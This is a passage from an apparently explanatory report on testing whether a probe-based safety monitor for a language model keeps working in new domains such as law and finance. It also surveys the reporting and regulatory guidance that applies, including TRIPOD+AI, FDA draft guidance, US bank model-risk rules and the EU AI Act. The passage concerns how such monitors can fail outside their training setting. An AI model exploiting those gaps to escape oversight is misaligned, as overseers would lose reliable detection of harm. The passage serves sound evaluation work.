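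Results from other domains could change the interpretation. If the monitor worked for bodily harm in general conversation but failed in both law and finance, it would probably be detecting physical danger. Training it on more kinds of medical emergency would then be unlikely to help the law firm.

A pass would apply only to the model and type of probe tested. Researchers could reuse the situations to test another model, but it would write different answers, so people would have to label the new answers.

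### What existing rules ask for

Medicine, banking and European law already have rules or guidelines relevant to using a model in a new setting. These mostly cover what to examine and report, so people must decide for themselves how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a 27-item checklist for medical studies that develop or test prediction models. Researchers following it should justify the number of cases, describe who judged the outcome and any steps to keep them from being influenced, identify differences between the development and test data, and state where readers can find the study's protocol and registration. These items would suit the monitor study well, but Collins and colleagues say that the checklist is a guide to reporting and doesn't measure quality. Basu and colleagues followed it in their triage study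 but didn't report how well the probe did on real messages alone.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on medical devices that use AI in 2025. According to Basu and colleagues, the draft emphasises transparency throughout a product's life, and the FDA expects clinicians to be able to tell when a model is wrong. A monitor could help clinicians do that if someone has tested it where they work.

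Bank regulators come closest to addressing the law firm's question. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaces guidance from 2011. It warns that "using a model beyond its intended purpose introduces additional uncertainty and risk". A bank that does so should consider further analysis of the new use and review its existing controls. The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The guidance also recommends criticism from experts independent enough to be objective, which is a good reason for the hospital's engineers not to run the study of their own monitor.

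However, the guidance isn't enforceable, and it's unclear whether it applies to a probe. It excludes generative AI but covers other kinds of AI model, and the probe is an ordinary statistical classifier that reads the activations of a generative model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two agencies, says the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative systems.

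The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and, as Basu and colleagues note, to be transparent enough for users to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that amendments had postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.
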